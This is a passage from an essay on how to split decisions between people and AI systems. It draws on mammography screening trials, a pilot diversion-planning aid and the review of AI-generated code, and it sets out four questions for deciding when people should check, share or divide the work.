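When the AI and the radiologist work in sequence, their roles are not fully separate. If the AI's summary leaves out an earlier cancer, that omission may lead the radiologist to misread the scan. According to AuntMinnie's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework*, Rajpurkar and Topol thought AI would have to handle such context much better before hospitals could widely let it go first. Dividing the cases between them separates the roles more clearly, at least for cases that only one of them reads.

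Rajpurkar and Topol did not want full automation, which they considered no better supported than full assistance. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* notes that Rajpurkar co-founded a radiology AI company, which gives him a commercial interest. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, goes further. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes him as saying that "a great deal of radiologists" could be replaced now. In the same article, Rishi Seth of Rad AI, another radiology AI company, replies that radiologists do more than analyse images. This objection is weaker for screening, where analysing images is most of the job.

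Some supporters of partnership accept autonomy for narrow tasks. *Beyond autonomy* (2026), a commentary that calls for "AI teammates" in medicine, makes an exception for low-risk, high-volume work such as reporting normal chest X-rays. Norman wanted more intelligent automation, but if automation became intelligent enough, it would not need a crew.

A hypothetical example illustrates when it helps to divide cases between people and an AI. Suppose the AI is right in 950 of 1,000 cases. People who check all its answers reject 5% of the right ones and correct 30% of the wrong ones. People who decide without the AI are right 90% of the time.

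| Arrangement | Right decisions in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| AI decides alone | 950 |
| People check every answer | 918 |
| AI decides the 600 cases it finds easiest, and is right in 99.5% of them; people decide the other 400 | 957 |
| AI decides 600 cases picked at random; people decide the other 400 | 930 |

Dividing cases between people and an AI works better than using the AI alone only if the AI keeps the right cases. The argument for separate roles therefore depends on whether the system can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong.

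### What is left once the words are set aside

Like the two aviation regulators, Klein's group and Shneiderman differ more in wording than in practice. Both could approve of an autopilot that shows how much of its available correction it is using and lets the crew set a lower limit. Johnson and colleagues reduced the requirements of interdependent work to three: people must be able to observe, predict and direct the machine, all of which someone who wants automation to be a tool could accept.

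Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, surveyed 1,534 Microsoft employees, of whom 732 rated qualities they wanted in a human co-worker and 802 rated the same qualities for an AI. The employees disagreed about whether an AI should show warmth, take initiative or own the outcome of its work. Managers and courts have to settle who owns an outcome, but a test can show whether an AI that takes initiative leads to better decisions on a particular task.

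The same is true of most of the dispute between partners, tools and separate roles. A buyer can work through four questions in this order:

1. Does a person have time to check the output? If not, a reviewer adds little more than a signature. The system should act alone if it is reliable enough and a needless action does little harm. Otherwise the organisation has to slow the work down, add staff or do without the system.
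2. Given that time, do people correct enough of the system's errors to outweigh the right answers they spoil? If so, they should share the decision with it.
3. If they do not, can the system, or a separate check on it, pick out the cases it is likely to get wrong? If so, the buyer should divide the cases. If not, every case has to go the same way, and the harm from the system's worst errors should decide whether people stay involved.
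4. Must people be able to do the work without the system? If so, they need to keep enough of it to stay in practice, whatever the other answers are.

The first consideration is how much time people will have on the job, because a test of how many errors they catch means little if it gives them ten times as long. The last is whether they will keep their skills, because preparing them for a failure next year can justify choosing a division of work that is less accurate today.

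### Reading screening scans

Breast-screening programmes across Europe have two people read every mammogram. About 97% of the scans are normal, according to the Berlin company Vara (The Next Web, *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*). No single scan is urgent, so readers have time to check an AI's output, but programmes are short of readers.

It is more doubtful whether they would catch its errors. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* applied AI scores to the scans of 99,489 women in Norway. The 55,150 scans with the lowest scores included 15 of the 688 cancers that screening had detected. A radiologist who checked only those scans would see one such cancer in about 3,700 scans, and people are poor at watching for anything so rare.

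Radiologists may also question an AI less over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists who used AI to look for blood clots in the lungs, across more than 100,000 scans. At first they rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have started checking less carefully.

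The answer to the third question has changed most since 2023. In Sweden's MASAI trial, AI sent low-risk scans to one reader and high-risk scans to two, so a person still saw every scan. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women were diagnosed between screenings with AI, compared with 1.76 without it. AI-supported screening therefore met the trial's standard for being no worse.

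In a later trial, AI cleared low-risk scans without anyone reading them. According to the abstract on the website of France's Institut national du cancer, radiologists' workload was 63.6% lower, and the programme found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3. The extra cancers must have come from the scans that people still read, since a cleared scan leads to no diagnosis. But 14.8% more women had to return for further tests, and the trial could not show that this was acceptably close to the usual rate. With ordinary digital mammograms, the programme recalled about 13 more women and found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women, or roughly eight extra recalls for each extra cancer.

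In September 2026, Vara received European certification for software that can report clearly normal mammograms by itself. At least one radiologist reads the rest. AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage* describes a monitoring system that sets each site's threshold and tracks changes in the site's equipment.

Such monitoring matters because accuracy varies between sites. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research up to 2025, gives AI an average score of 0.89, where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect, but the score in a new programme could plausibly be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96. The review concluded that the evidence did not support AI as an autonomous replacement for radiologists. It predates MASAI's figures on cancers found between screenings, and clearing only the most obviously normal scans is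 a narrower job than replacing a radiologist, but its advice to validate the software locally still holds.

Better warnings of doubtful cases would help too. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports on mammography software that indicates how reliable its reading is. The software found 93% of cancers, and 94.6% of the scans it called negative were free of cancer. The second figure would be poor for a screening programme. If 7 women in 1,000 have cancer, software that called every scan negative would be right 99.3% of the time. The test must have used a group in which cancer was far more common, so its results are weak evidence of how the software would perform in ordinary screening.

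The fourth question is less pressing here, because a programme can postpone reading scans for a few days if the software fails. But trainees need to see many normal scans to learn what normal looks like. Rajpurkar suggests that a hospital could have AI read scans first overnight and the doctor read them first during teaching.

In 2023 it was sensible to insist that a person read every scan. A programme that has tested the software on its own scans now has good grounds to let the software clear the plainly normal ones, provided the programme can handle the extra recalls. British programmes are testing a more cautious arrangement, in which AI replaces one of the two readers. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the trial will enrol 700,000 women at 30 sites.

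### Planning a flight diversion

A crew that has to divert for a sick passenger usually has several minutes, which is enough time to question a recommendation. Whether pilots catch enough of a decision aid's errors is less clear. In Zhang's simulator study, recommendations drew pilots towards Hanover, which was congested, but one scenario designed to mislead pilots cannot show how often such software is right. There is also not always a single right airport against which to score the crew.

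The stronger reason to share this decision is that the crew and the software have different information. Johnson and Vera point out that pilots set the flight plan, decide whether an automatic landing is appropriate and talk to air traffic control throughout the flight. Software without traffic data can't ask a controller about delays at Hanover, as a crew can, and it may not detect that the information is missing.

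The crew also has to keep the skill of choosing an airport, because engineers can't repair the software during a flight. For now, the best arrangement is an aid that keeps the crew informed throughout the flight and recommends an airport once they have their own plan. Airlines should test this again as the software improves. A system with live traffic data and access to runway notices might avoid the Hanover mistake, and crews might then do better to follow its advice more often.

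The answer changes if both pilots are unconscious. Nobody can check the system's decisions, and a system that picks an airport and lands there only has to be better than leaving the aircraft with nobody flying it.

### Reviewing AI-written code

With AI-written code, the answer to the first question can change within months. Suppose that five developers receive 60 changes a day from their coding agents, and that a proper review takes 20 minutes. Reviewing them all takes 20 hours, or four hours each. If faster agents double the number of changes, each developer has to spend eight hours a day on reviews. The team may go on approving every change, but at some point it will stop reading them properly. (These figures are invented.)

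AI can shift work from the person who produces something to the person who receives it. Choudhuri and colleagues cite a survey in which 38% of US desk workers said they had received "workslop", or poor AI-generated work, from someone else. These workers estimated that dealing with it took them 3.4 hours a month. The survey covered office work in general, but a developer who approves an agent's code without reading it leaves the next person with the same problem.

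A team can answer the second question by planting faults in real changes and counting how many its reviewers find. It should use its current agents, because newer models make fewer and different mistakes, and a result from 2023 would be a poor guide to how today's reviewers perform. Code reviewers have an advantage over radiologists because automated tests can check much of the work in seconds.

The team can sort the agent's changes by what they could damage rather than by how confident the agent is. A new sentence on a help page can go live once the tests pass, but a developer reads any change that affects payments, passwords or customers' records. This rule will miss a harmless-looking change that breaks the payment system indirectly, so the tests for every change have to cover payments.

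Using several models as checkers might catch some of the remaining faults. Choudhuri and colleagues had three models from different companies independently apply the researchers' labels to interview transcripts. At least two models had to apply a label for it to count, and two researchers reviewed each result. A software team could similarly use the "arguing machines" method to send a change to a developer whenever the models disagree, although this method would still miss mistakes that all the models make.

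Developers also need to be able to repair the system when the agents cannot. Nash's incident reports suggest that people usually have to help once a failure is serious. A developer who has only approved changes may not know the code well enough to repair it under pressure. The team could have each developer write part of the system by hand and occasionally practise repairing a fault without the agents. This slows the team somewhat every week, and they will see the benefit only when something breaks.
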